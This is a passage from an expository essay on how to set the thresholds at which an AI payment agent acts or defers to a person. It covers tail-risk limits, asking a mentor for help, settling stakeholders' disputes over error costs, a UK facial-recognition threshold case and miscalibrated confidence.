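A designer can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst X% of cases, for a chosen X. Consider two agents that each handle 1,000 payments and make 9 errors. The steady agent's errors each cost as much as 20 reviews. The erratic agent makes eight errors that cost 10 reviews each and one that costs 100. Both agents have the same error rate and the same total cost of 180 reviews.

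The worst 0.5% of cases are the five most expensive payments. Their average cost is 20 reviews for the steady agent and (100 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 28 reviews for the erratic agent. A limit of 25 on this CVaR would allow the steady agent and rule out the erratic one.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution to a small minimization problem. If s is the share of worst cases, CVaR is the smallest value that

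t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / s

can take for any choice of t. The best t is the loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. For the erratic agent, that is 10 reviews. Only one payment costs more than 10, and it does so by 90, so the average excess is 90 / 1,000 = 0.09. Dividing by 0.5% gives 18, and adding t gives 28 again. A poor choice of t makes the result too high, never too low. With t at zero, for example, it is 36.

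The designer must average the CVaR over a share of cases smaller than the share that cause a loss. Otherwise, the CVaR is just a multiple of the average loss. Here, the worst 5% of cases are 50 payments, which include all 9 errors and 41 payments that cause no loss. The CVaR is 3.6 reviews for both agents, 20 times the average loss.

### Keeping CVaR within a target

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method for limiting the average loss could also limit CVaR. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, show that it can, if the losses have a known cap. For an abstention threshold, their method works as follows:

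1. Choose t from data other than the calibration set.
2. Replace each calibration loss L with t + max(L − t, 0) / s, and transform the cap in the same way.
3. Apply ordinary conformal risk control to the transformed losses and cap.

These steps keep the expected transformed loss on a new case within the target. CVaR is at most that expectation for any t the designer picks, so it stays within the target too. The proof also requires exchangeable cases and losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes.

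Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity using predicted prices. Their version of abstaining was to shrink every planned trade by a common factor, down to zero if necessary. For the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of days, they tried three limits on the average loss (the CVaR), and it stayed within the limit in every setting. Protecting against rarer losses lowered the average result, measured as profit less penalties for straining the battery or leaving it too full or too empty. With a limit of 10, moving from the worst 10% of days to the worst 1% cut that result from 35.6 to 9.0. Results were 7.2% to 22.6% better when the researchers trained the price model with the CVaR limit in place than when they applied the limit to a finished model.

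However, the cap was set at 100 because no loss in the training and validation data had exceeded it. A price spike worse than any in those data would break the guarantee, and such spikes are the main reason to control tail losses.

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. After each case, their controller tightens its threshold if the transformed loss was above the target and relaxes it otherwise. It also keeps updating t. If losses stay between known limits, the CVaR of the losses so far ends up near or below the target, even when an adversary picks the cases.

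One test used a filter on a language model's answers. The loss was the highest toxicity score among the answers shown, or zero if every answer was withheld. A second model was used in place of human raters. The target was an average score of 0.1 in the worst 15% of cases. The controller kept the average close to this target whether the answers' toxicity was stable, rose steadily or jumped up and down. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 cases was far too strict. In the other test, the controller divided money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, aiming for an average loss of 1% on the worst 15% of days. The rolling CVaR rose modestly in crises such as 2008, but its average over the period was close to the target.

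Catastrophes are much rarer than the worst 15% of cases, and the method's guarantee weakens quickly for rarer events. The permitted excess over the target shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper's bounds imply that about 23,000 cases would guarantee an excess below 0.1 for the worst 15%, but the same guarantee for the worst 1% would take over 600 million. The controller also reacts to a large loss only after it has happened, which doesn't help a company that the first such loss would bankrupt.

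### How much data a guarantee needs

CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, doesn't solve the problem of an infinite mean. The mean is a weighted average of the losses in the worst cases and in all the others, so if it is infinite and the other losses are finite, CVaR must be infinite too. With Pareto costs, the most expensive 1% of errors cost as much as 200 reviews on average at an index of 2, about 7,200 at 1.1, and an infinite amount at 1.

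A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of losses also needs a cap on the size of a loss. Suppose a company has checked 1,000 payments without finding a loss. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each payment would be absent from a sample of that size about 90% of the time. If the loss from such an event has no limit, the company can't use the sample to put an upper bound on its expected loss.

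Even with a cap, the amount of data needed is large. If the agent pays from an account that never holds more than 50,000 euros, a single payment can lose at most 10,000 reviews' worth of money. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss. To keep the expected loss per payment at or below 1 review, the company needs

10,000 / (n + 1) ≤ 1,

or at least 9,999 calibration cases, even if none of them shows a loss. That target is lax, since reviewing every payment would cost the same. Acting on bands A and B loses an average of 0.18 reviews per payment when an error costs 20. If the calibration set showed that average and the target were 0.2, the company would need about 500,000 cases.

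The company could instead certify a low error rate, without considering how severe the errors are. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls below 5% when n is about 3 / r, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
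|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error.

Passing may not be enough either. If each error could cost as much as 10,000 reviews, an error rate of 0.1% would allow an expected loss of 10 reviews per payment, when checking the payment would cost only one. The company would have to rule out an error rate of 0.01%, which takes 30,000 clean cases. Few companies will have that many before they change the model and have to start again. For rare and very costly errors, limiting how much the agent can lose will usually protect them more than calibrating its threshold.

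### Is an infinite expected loss realistic?

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) pointed out that people have to learn the parameters of a risk from limited data. Even after they update their beliefs correctly, their remaining uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be in a model with known parameters.

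Suppose the company thinks the tail index for its payments is probably 1.1 but gives a 5% chance to 0.9. The expected cost of an error is the average over both possibilities, and it is infinite because the cost at 0.9 is infinite. More data would lower the 5%, but the average would stay infinite as long as there was any chance that the index was 0.9.

Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, holds that under certain conditions the expected loss from a risk such as climate change is infinite and standard economic analysis can't be applied to it. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He traced the infinite loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure.

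The account balance limits our company's exposure. The table shows the mean cost of an error, measured in reviews, when every loss above a cap is reduced to the cap.

| Tail index | No cap | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 60 | 78 |
| 1 | Infinite | 79 | 125 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 110 | 226 |

Acting on band A alone is best when an error costs between 33 and 200 reviews. With a cap of 10,000, the agent should therefore make the band A payments at all four tail indices, and the band B payments as well if the index is 2. The company can choose a sensible policy without knowing whether the uncapped mean is finite.

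This answers Weitzman only where someone can name the cap. He was concerned with catastrophes for which prior knowledge can't place narrow enough bounds on the damage. The damage is just as hard to bound for an agent that can release customers' medical records or change a power station's software. At an index of 0.9, raising the cap from 10,000 to 1,000,000 reviews changes the best policy from acting on band A to deferring everything, and the company can't tell from past losses which cap is right. Nordhaus conceded, in a passage quoted by The Old Canard (2014), a blog, that the data often "speak softly or not at all" about extreme events. His reply is convincing for an agent with a small account, but if an agent has wide access, the company should restrict that access before calculating a threshold.

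### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Researchers have also studied whether an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe by asking a person for help, without assigning catastrophe a numerical penalty. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent meets a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the product of these chances is the probability that the agent gets through the whole series safely. The goal is to come as close as possible to the mentor's own probability while asking about a shrinking share of cases.

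They assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in very similar ones, but first prove that the goal is still impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the safe action in one region gives no clue about the safe action in the next. An agent that seldom asks the mentor must guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough series the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

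It becomes possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. To learn the policy, the agent asks the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero.

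This agent's threshold is based on how unfamiliar a situation is, so the designer doesn't need to set an error cost or a target error rate. But the agent can ask a very large number of questions. Ignoring constants, the proven upper limit over a million steps is about 100,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if it takes ten numbers. The result is also only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

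Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also do their job well. Caution alone isn't enough, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting failure, and an agent can't tell which without help. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent's average reward can approach its mentor's while its questions become rarer, even if it can never start over after a mistake. For situations described by ten numbers, the corresponding limit on questions falls only to about 530,000 in a million steps.

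Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Acting gains at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the loss can grow as cases become less familiar. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss from that one decision. Their algorithm therefore limits the loss from any one action by acting only within a trusted region of fairly familiar cases. It stops acting in any part of that region where results prove bad. The algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero, provided that cases keep coming from the same distribution and similar cases have similar results. If every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this.

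*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a rule that resembles Chow's, except that the designer chooses the penalty to make the agent cautious and doesn't try to estimate a real loss. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large penalty, a reward of −L, is possible. It hands control to a mentor when its expected average reward, weighted toward the near future, falls to −1 or below. This happens whenever the agent sees at least a 2 / (L + 1) chance of receiving −L from then on. If L is 999, that chance is 0.2%.

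In a new situation the agent can't rule out the penalty, so it hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the penalty L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program can describe unless a mentor has caused it first. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor while calling on mentors less and less often. But each extra bit in the shortest description of the event doubles the penalty required, and no computer can run the agent exactly as they define it. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, not only dangerous ones. Stating a huge penalty in a language model's prompt is a much weaker measure, since the model may not act on it.

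### When waiting is dangerous too

All these results depend on a safe alternative to acting. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining never does any harm, and the other three papers rely on a mentor who can step in at once. In an emergency, both assumptions may be false. During the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars added to the congestion while they waited in the road for a reply.

If the mean cost of a wrong payment is infinite and the reviewer errs on 2% of payments, acting and deferring both have infinite expected cost, so Chow's rule can't compare them. We can still cap the loss at L and see what happens as L grows. The agent should defer when p − e > c / L, where e is the reviewer's chance of error. As L grows, this condition approaches p > e, so whoever is less likely to err should decide. The agent should therefore make the payments in band A, where it errs on 0.5%, and defer the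 rest.

When delay can do damage, the deferral cost should include the expected damage. For example, the company's agent might notice strange transfers at night and estimate a 40% chance that a thief is emptying the account. It can freeze the account or leave a message for someone to read in the morning. Freezing the account by mistake would delay wages and cost the same as 200 reviews. Leaving a real thief alone until morning would cost the same as 10,000 reviews.

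Freezing the account has an expected cost of 60% × 200 = 120 reviews, while waiting has an expected cost of 1 + 40% × 10,000 = 4,001. The agent should therefore freeze the account even though that is probably the wrong call, and the same holds for any error probability below about 98%. A 5% threshold or a 2% error-rate target would have made it wait.

During the day, a person might answer within a minute, before a thief could take more than 100 times the cost of a review. Asking first would then have an expected cost of 1 + 40% × 100 = 41 reviews, less than the 120 for an immediate freeze, so the agent should ask.

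## When people disagree about what an error costs

So far, only the company has estimated what a wrong payment costs, but the people waiting for the money may disagree. Suppose all 1,000 payments in the running example go to one large supplier. The company puts the cost of a wrong payment at 60 euros, mainly for the staff time it takes to get the money back. The supplier puts it at 800 euros, because a missing payment holds up its orders.

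With a 5-euro review, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 8.3% for the payer and 0.6% for the supplier. The supplier's cost per error is 13 times the payer's, but the two still agree about most of the payments. Both would let the agent make the payments in band A, which are wrong 0.5% of the time, and both would defer bands C to E, which are wrong at least 10% of the time. They differ only over the 200 payments in band B. Reviewing those costs 1,000 euros and prevents 6 errors, or about 167 euros per error. The two sides therefore need to agree only on whether preventing a wrong payment is worth 167 euros, even if they still disagree about what one costs.

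They can argue about that with evidence, such as how long the bank took to return past payments and what the delays cost the supplier. If both are estimating the same total loss, at least one of them is wrong, and the records may show which. If each is counting only its own loss, both can be right, but the payer's figure of 60 euros leaves out the supplier's loss. A wrong payment then costs the two of them 860 euros together, which puts the threshold at 0.58%, so the agent should act on band A alone.

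### Asking for a ratio or a threshold

The most direct way to find out how people weigh two kinds of error is to ask how many times worse one is than the other, but people find this hard to answer. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to compare missed cancers with false alarms. All ten could say which was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

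It may be easier to say at what level of risk one would act. Decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging medical predictions, uses this threshold probability to work out the ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20%, the two choices are equally good for him, so

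20% × harm of a missed cancer = 80% × harm of an unnecessary biopsy.

He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the same conversion to sending tissue samples to an expert. At a 5% threshold, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times. Chow's rule gives 20 instead of 19 because it also counts the cost of necessary reviews.

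The method then scores each policy by its net benefit, which is the number of problems caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by p / (1 − p) for a threshold p. An agent that acts on bands A and B defers 45 wrong payments and 155 correct ones. If it acts on A alone, it defers 51 wrong payments and 349 correct ones.

| Whose threshold | Net benefit of acting on A | Net benefit of acting on A and B |
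|---|---|---|
| Payer (8.3%) | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Supplier (0.6%) | 48.8 | 44.0 |

A decision curve plots these scores for every threshold. The two policies' curves cross at 3%, the error probability in band B. The payer and the supplier can therefore use the same chart to see where they disagree.

A stated threshold can be misleading, though, because it also depends on how well people think the intervention works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and has a 1% chance of a serious side effect. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug halved the risk, the threshold would be 2%. Similarly, two suppliers who agree about the harm of a wrong payment may name different thresholds because one trusts the reviewers less.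 The company should ask about the harm and the reviewers separately.

### Comparing pairs

People can also reveal their costs by choosing between results. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, call this metric elicitation. In the version that Ali and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to estimate the probability of each outcome, and record its mistakes at every threshold.
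2. Take five evenly spaced thresholds, from 0 to 100%. Show the person the results at neighbouring thresholds, two at a time, and ask which they prefer.
3. Keep the half of the range that the answers point to.
4. Repeat with five new thresholds inside that half, until the range is narrow enough, and use its midpoint.

The search works because someone with consistent preferences will like the results more as the threshold approaches their ideal and less as it moves past it. Each round halves the range, so a precise answer takes few questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method using such comparisons could need substantially fewer questions, and that their method tolerates some inconsistency in the answers.

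For the payments, the company could ask people whether they prefer 200 reviews and 9 wrong payments or 400 reviews and 3 wrong payments. Anyone who picks the first option values preventing a wrong payment at less than 167 euros, whether or not they could have named a figure.

Ali and colleagues tried the method on ten graduates aged 25 to 28, using a model that diagnoses breast cancer. Six of them ended up with thresholds between 12.5% and 14.1%, two had a threshold of 3.1%, and the other two had 32.8% and 35.9%. The two most cautious people therefore judged a missed cancer to be about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, while the least cautious judged it to be less than twice as bad. The 31 is rough because the search stopped when the range of possible thresholds was still about 3 percentage points wide, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 63.

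Each participant then chose between 15 more pairs of results. The inferred costs predicted at least 87% of the choices for nine of the ten participants, and 73% for the tenth. The study didn't compare this with a simpler method, so it doesn't show how much the search improves on a guess. The participants agreed that comparing pairs was easier than naming a cost, and said that a description of what each mistake would do to a patient would have helped them.

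### Surveying the people affected

A preference survey can cover more than two kinds of outcome. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give to each difference. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses such a survey of heart-failure patients to set a significance threshold. The approach resembles Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis of drug approval, except that the costs come from patients' choices instead of national health statistics.

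The survey measured how patients weighed extra years of life against complications and deaths caused by a device. Chaudhuri and colleagues imagined a device that, if it worked, would give patients one more year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It would also raise the complication rate by 10 percentage points and the 30-day death rate by half a percentage point. By the patients' weights, approving such a device if it was useless was 3.5 times as bad as rejecting it if it was useful. With an even chance that the device worked and 600 patients in each group, the best Type I error rate was 3.2%. The customary 2.5% would be best for patients who considered a wrong approval about 4.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

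The patients disagreed widely. For the more risk-tolerant group, the best rate was 9.4%. For the risk-averse group, the device wasn't worth having even if it worked, so the regulator should reject it without a trial. The overall figure of 3.2% suits neither group. The result also depends on how the researchers describe the device. If it gave patients 0.8 extra years instead of one, the best rate would fall to 0.4%.

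The threshold also depends on who is surveyed. Patients who already had a heart device were more often in the risk-tolerant group, so a manufacturer that surveyed only its existing customers would probably get a more lenient threshold. Device makers and the FDA funded this study, and several of its authors worked for the manufacturers.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one in three chance of no deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option. A company might likewise get different answers if it tells people that its agent makes 98.9% of its payments correctly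 than if it tells them that 9 payments in 800 go wrong. It should show everyone both versions, though that won't stop people with a stake in the result from exaggerating.

### Settling on one threshold

The payer and the supplier have each stated the cost of an error, but the agent needs a single threshold. The table compares some ways of choosing one. For the vote, the payer's bank joins as a third voter and puts the cost of an error at 100 euros.

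| Method | Error cost it leads to (euros) | Agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two costs | 430 | A |
| Average the two thresholds | 112 | A and B |
| Take the most cautious figure | 800 | A |
| Add the two losses | 860 | A |
| Vote, with the bank included | 100 | A and B |

Averaging makes sense if both figures estimate the same loss. The company should then average the costs, not the thresholds, for the same reason as when it is unsure of the cost. The weights hardly matter here, because band B goes to review as long as the supplier's estimate gets more than about 14% of the weight. But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the supplier claimed 5,000 euros, the average would be 2,530 euros and the agent would have to defer everything, including band A.

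**Taking the most cautious figure** limits the loss if the company uses the wrong party's figure. If the payer's 60 euros is correct, reviewing band B wastes 640 euros, since it costs 1,000 euros and saves 360. If the supplier's 800 euros is correct, failing to review band B wastes 3,800 euros. However, this rule lets anyone stop the agent from making any payments by claiming that an error costs more than 1,000 euros, and in a large group somebody probably will.

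**Voting** is harder to manipulate. Each party prefers the policy closest to its own threshold, so a majority vote leads to the middle figure. The supplier therefore gains nothing by raising its claim from 800 euros to 5,000. But a vote doesn't account for how much each party stands to gain or lose. If the figures are separate losses, letting the agent act on band B saves the payer 640 euros and costs the supplier 4,800. The result also depends on who votes. If a second supplier took the bank's place, band B would go to review.

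**Bargaining** accounts for the size of the stakes. The supplier could offer to pay the 1,000 euros for reviewing band B. It would avoid 4,800 euros in losses, and the payer would save 360 euros on errors at no cost. The offer would also test the supplier's claim, because a supplier that really loses 800 euros per error should be willing to pay 167 euros to prevent one. Alternatively, the contract could require the payer to compensate the supplier 800 euros for each wrong payment. An error would then cost the payer 860 euros, and the payer would review band B under Chow's rule without anyone supervising the threshold.

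Compensation is probably the best answer for businesses that already have a contract and can agree on what a loss is worth. It works less well for people who have little money or no say in the decision. A patient can't pay a hospital to check more scans, and a poor person may offer little to prevent a mistake that could harm them badly. In such cases, the designer should add up estimates of everyone's losses and state whose losses the total includes.

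### Is an error rate more neutral?

Agreeing on an error rate may not let the parties avoid this argument, even though a rate sounds like a technical standard. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner applied the point to statistical significance levels, which he said reflect how much risk of a mistake a person is willing to take. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

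In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act on it. The same finding may affect many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all.

Rudner had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. This reply isn't entirely convincing, because people can give their best estimate without treating it as settled, as a weather forecaster can when giving a 30% chance of rain.

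The philosopher Heather Douglas made a stronger claim in 2000, arguing that values also affect the steps that come before the probability. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides but counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A scientist who is more worried about missing a cancer risk has a reason to count the borderline slides as tumours.

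The same problem arises in labelling payments. Suppose 4 of the 6 wrong payments in band B went to the right supplier with the wrong invoice number. If the payer doesn't count these as errors, band B has an error probability of 1%, and reviewing it costs 500 euros per error prevented. Even if the two sides had agreed to use the average cost of 430 euros, the agent would act on band B, and the payer would have got the result it wanted by changing the definition of an error.

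Jeffrey's division of labour fits Chow's rule well. The agent estimates the chance that a payment is wrong, and the payer and the supplier can each apply their own costs to that estimate. They can share the estimate provided they agree on what counts as an error. Somebody still has to make a value judgement when choosing the threshold, because the agent can use only one for each payment.

An error-rate target also contains a value judgement, and it can be one that neither side would make. The 2% limit on payments made implies that an error costs 50 euros, which is lower than either party's figure. It lets the agent make most of the payments in band C, although both parties want those reviewed. A 1% limit implies a cost of about 167 euros, which is the figure the payer and the supplier disagree about.

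### A disputed threshold in British policing

British police had a similar dispute over a system that searches about 19 million custody photographs for people who look like a suspect. The system withholds any candidate whose similarity score is below a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the system stricter.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

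At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, such a fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. But those percentages include both useful and wrong leads, so we can't tell from them how many true matches the police gave up for each false match they avoided.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) later tested the same software by searching for 401 people among about 180,000 images, and the results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.9, the software found 91.9% of the true matches and returned no false ones. At 0.8, it wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people who weren't in the database, 5.5% of those for Black people and 9.9% of those for Black women. The threshold of 0.9 looks much better, but most of the test photographs were of good quality, and images from real investigations may be much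 worse. The authorities also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using.

The government defends these searches by saying that people check the results. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine any potential match, and the police must look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office says that when there is a true match, the setting the police use finds it in over 99% of searches. The human checks reduce the harm from a false match but don't eliminate it. The police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

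The police forces that asked for the lower threshold would have lost leads under the higher one, while much of the harm from false matches falls on people whose photographs are in the database, who had no part in the decision. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had no part in it either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

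In November 2026 the government announced plans for an independent watchdog, compulsory testing for bias and a legal code of practice. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A replacement algorithm, which the Home Office describes as free of bias, will be available from 2027. A better algorithm makes the trade-off less severe, but police will still have to choose a threshold, and the announcement doesn't say who would approve it.

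### What European law lets people contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

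Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so adding a person who simply follows the score doesn't avoid the rule on automated decisions. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. An applicant might then learn that she was just below a cut-off, but the ruling gives her no right to have it moved.

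The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it lets the providers choose those thresholds. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, so the start date of any particular duty needs checking.

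Neither law would be much help to the supplier in our example. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the supplier has to rely on its contract.

For people the GDPR protects, the threshold affects which rights they have. If an agent decides a case alone, the person may be able to demand human review afterwards. If the agent defers and a reviewer makes a genuine decision, Article 22 may no longer apply. In either case, the person can challenge the result, but the challenge need not change the threshold the company applies to everyone else.

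The GDPR does offer one way to raise the issue earlier. Before a company starts using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 requires it to assess the effects and, where appropriate, to ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. During that consultation, the company could show them the error cost it has assumed and ask whether they accept it.

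## What happens when the agent's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule relies on the agent's probabilities, so if they are wrong, the agent may answer when it should abstain or abstain when it should answer. A designer who sets the threshold to meet a target error rate counts the agent's actual errors instead. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the probabilities.

### Understating every risk

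Suppose the agent in the running example states a quarter of the true error probability for every payment. It then puts the chance of error at 0.75% in band B, 2.5% in band C and about 6% in band D. With a 5% threshold, it acts on band C as well as A and B, and the total cost rises from the equivalent of 380 reviews to 480. Its stated probabilities imply about 5 errors in the 900 payments it acts on, but it makes 19.

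Dividing every error probability by four has the same effect on Chow's rule as dividing the error cost by four. The rule therefore tolerates miscalibration as well as it does a rough cost estimate. The agent could state error probabilities anywhere from just over half to about 1.6 times their true values without changing any decision.

This fault doesn't affect a designer who limits errors to 2% of payments made, because it leaves the order of the payments unchanged. If the designer keeps each band whole, the agent still stops after band B.

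That protects the company from the agent's mistake but not from a badly chosen target. If the designer lets the error rate reach the full 2%, the total cost is equivalent to about 468 reviews, almost as much as under Chow's rule with the wrong probabilities.

### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose instead that the agent confuses two bands and gives band C payments a 3% chance of error and band B payments a 10% chance. Under Chow's rule, it then makes the 100 riskier payments and defers the 200 safer ones, bringing the total number of reviews to 560. The 2% limit gives the same policy, because bands A and C together contain 13 errors in 700 payments (1.9%) and adding B would raise the rate to 2.1%. The agent meets its target, so the company can't tell from the error rate that it is reviewing the wrong payments.

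Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the gap between a system and an ideal version that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. They show that a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't close this gap, because the system would still accept the same cases at any given coverage. In their image-recognition tests, temperature scaling, a standard correction, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most.

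However, their measure holds coverage fixed, while recalibration changes coverage under Chow's rule. Correcting the agent that states only a quarter of each risk would not change the ranking of its payments by risk, but it would stop the agent from acting on band C.

Uneven miscalibration also makes the agent rank payments in the wrong order of risk. Suppose half the payments in each band are in a foreign currency, and the agent understates the risk fourfold only for those. It then gives a foreign payment in band C an error probability of 2.5% and a domestic one in band B 3%. Any single threshold that lets the agent make the domestic payment also lets it make the foreign one, which is over three times as likely to be wrong. The total cost is 430 reviews with the 5% threshold and 420 with the best single threshold. Using separate thresholds of 5% for domestic payments and 1.25% for foreign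 ones brings it back to 380.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class the model can predict. Where two classes overlap, a model may overestimate the probability of one and underestimate that of the other. With a single threshold, it then accepts too many predictions of the first class and rejects too many of the second. A stricter threshold for the first class and a looser one for the second can correct both mistakes.

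According to the paper, for any rejection rate there are class thresholds at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This follows because setting all the class thresholds equal reproduces the single one. The researchers also tested the method on satellite-style images of English farmland, where two models had to tell apart five types of land, such as stubble and potatoes. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at rejection rates up to 20%. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a sample better than one. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new images.

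### Routing IT tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, measured the cost of miscalibration on 47,837 support tickets, each belonging in one of eight queues. Gupta set illustrative costs of 0 for a correct route, 1 for sending the ticket to a person and 5 for a wrong route, and assumed that people never misroute a ticket. With these costs, Chow's threshold is a 20% chance of error.

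The table shows the results for one of the four trained classifiers, a simple model based on word frequencies, on 9,567 test tickets.

| Threshold (stated error probability) | Tickets routed | Errors among routed tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (route everything) | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
| 50% | 81.0% | 7.9% | 0.510 |
| 40% | 70.5% | 5.0% | 0.472 |
| 30% | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.494 |
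| 20% | 48.7% | 1.8% | 0.556 |
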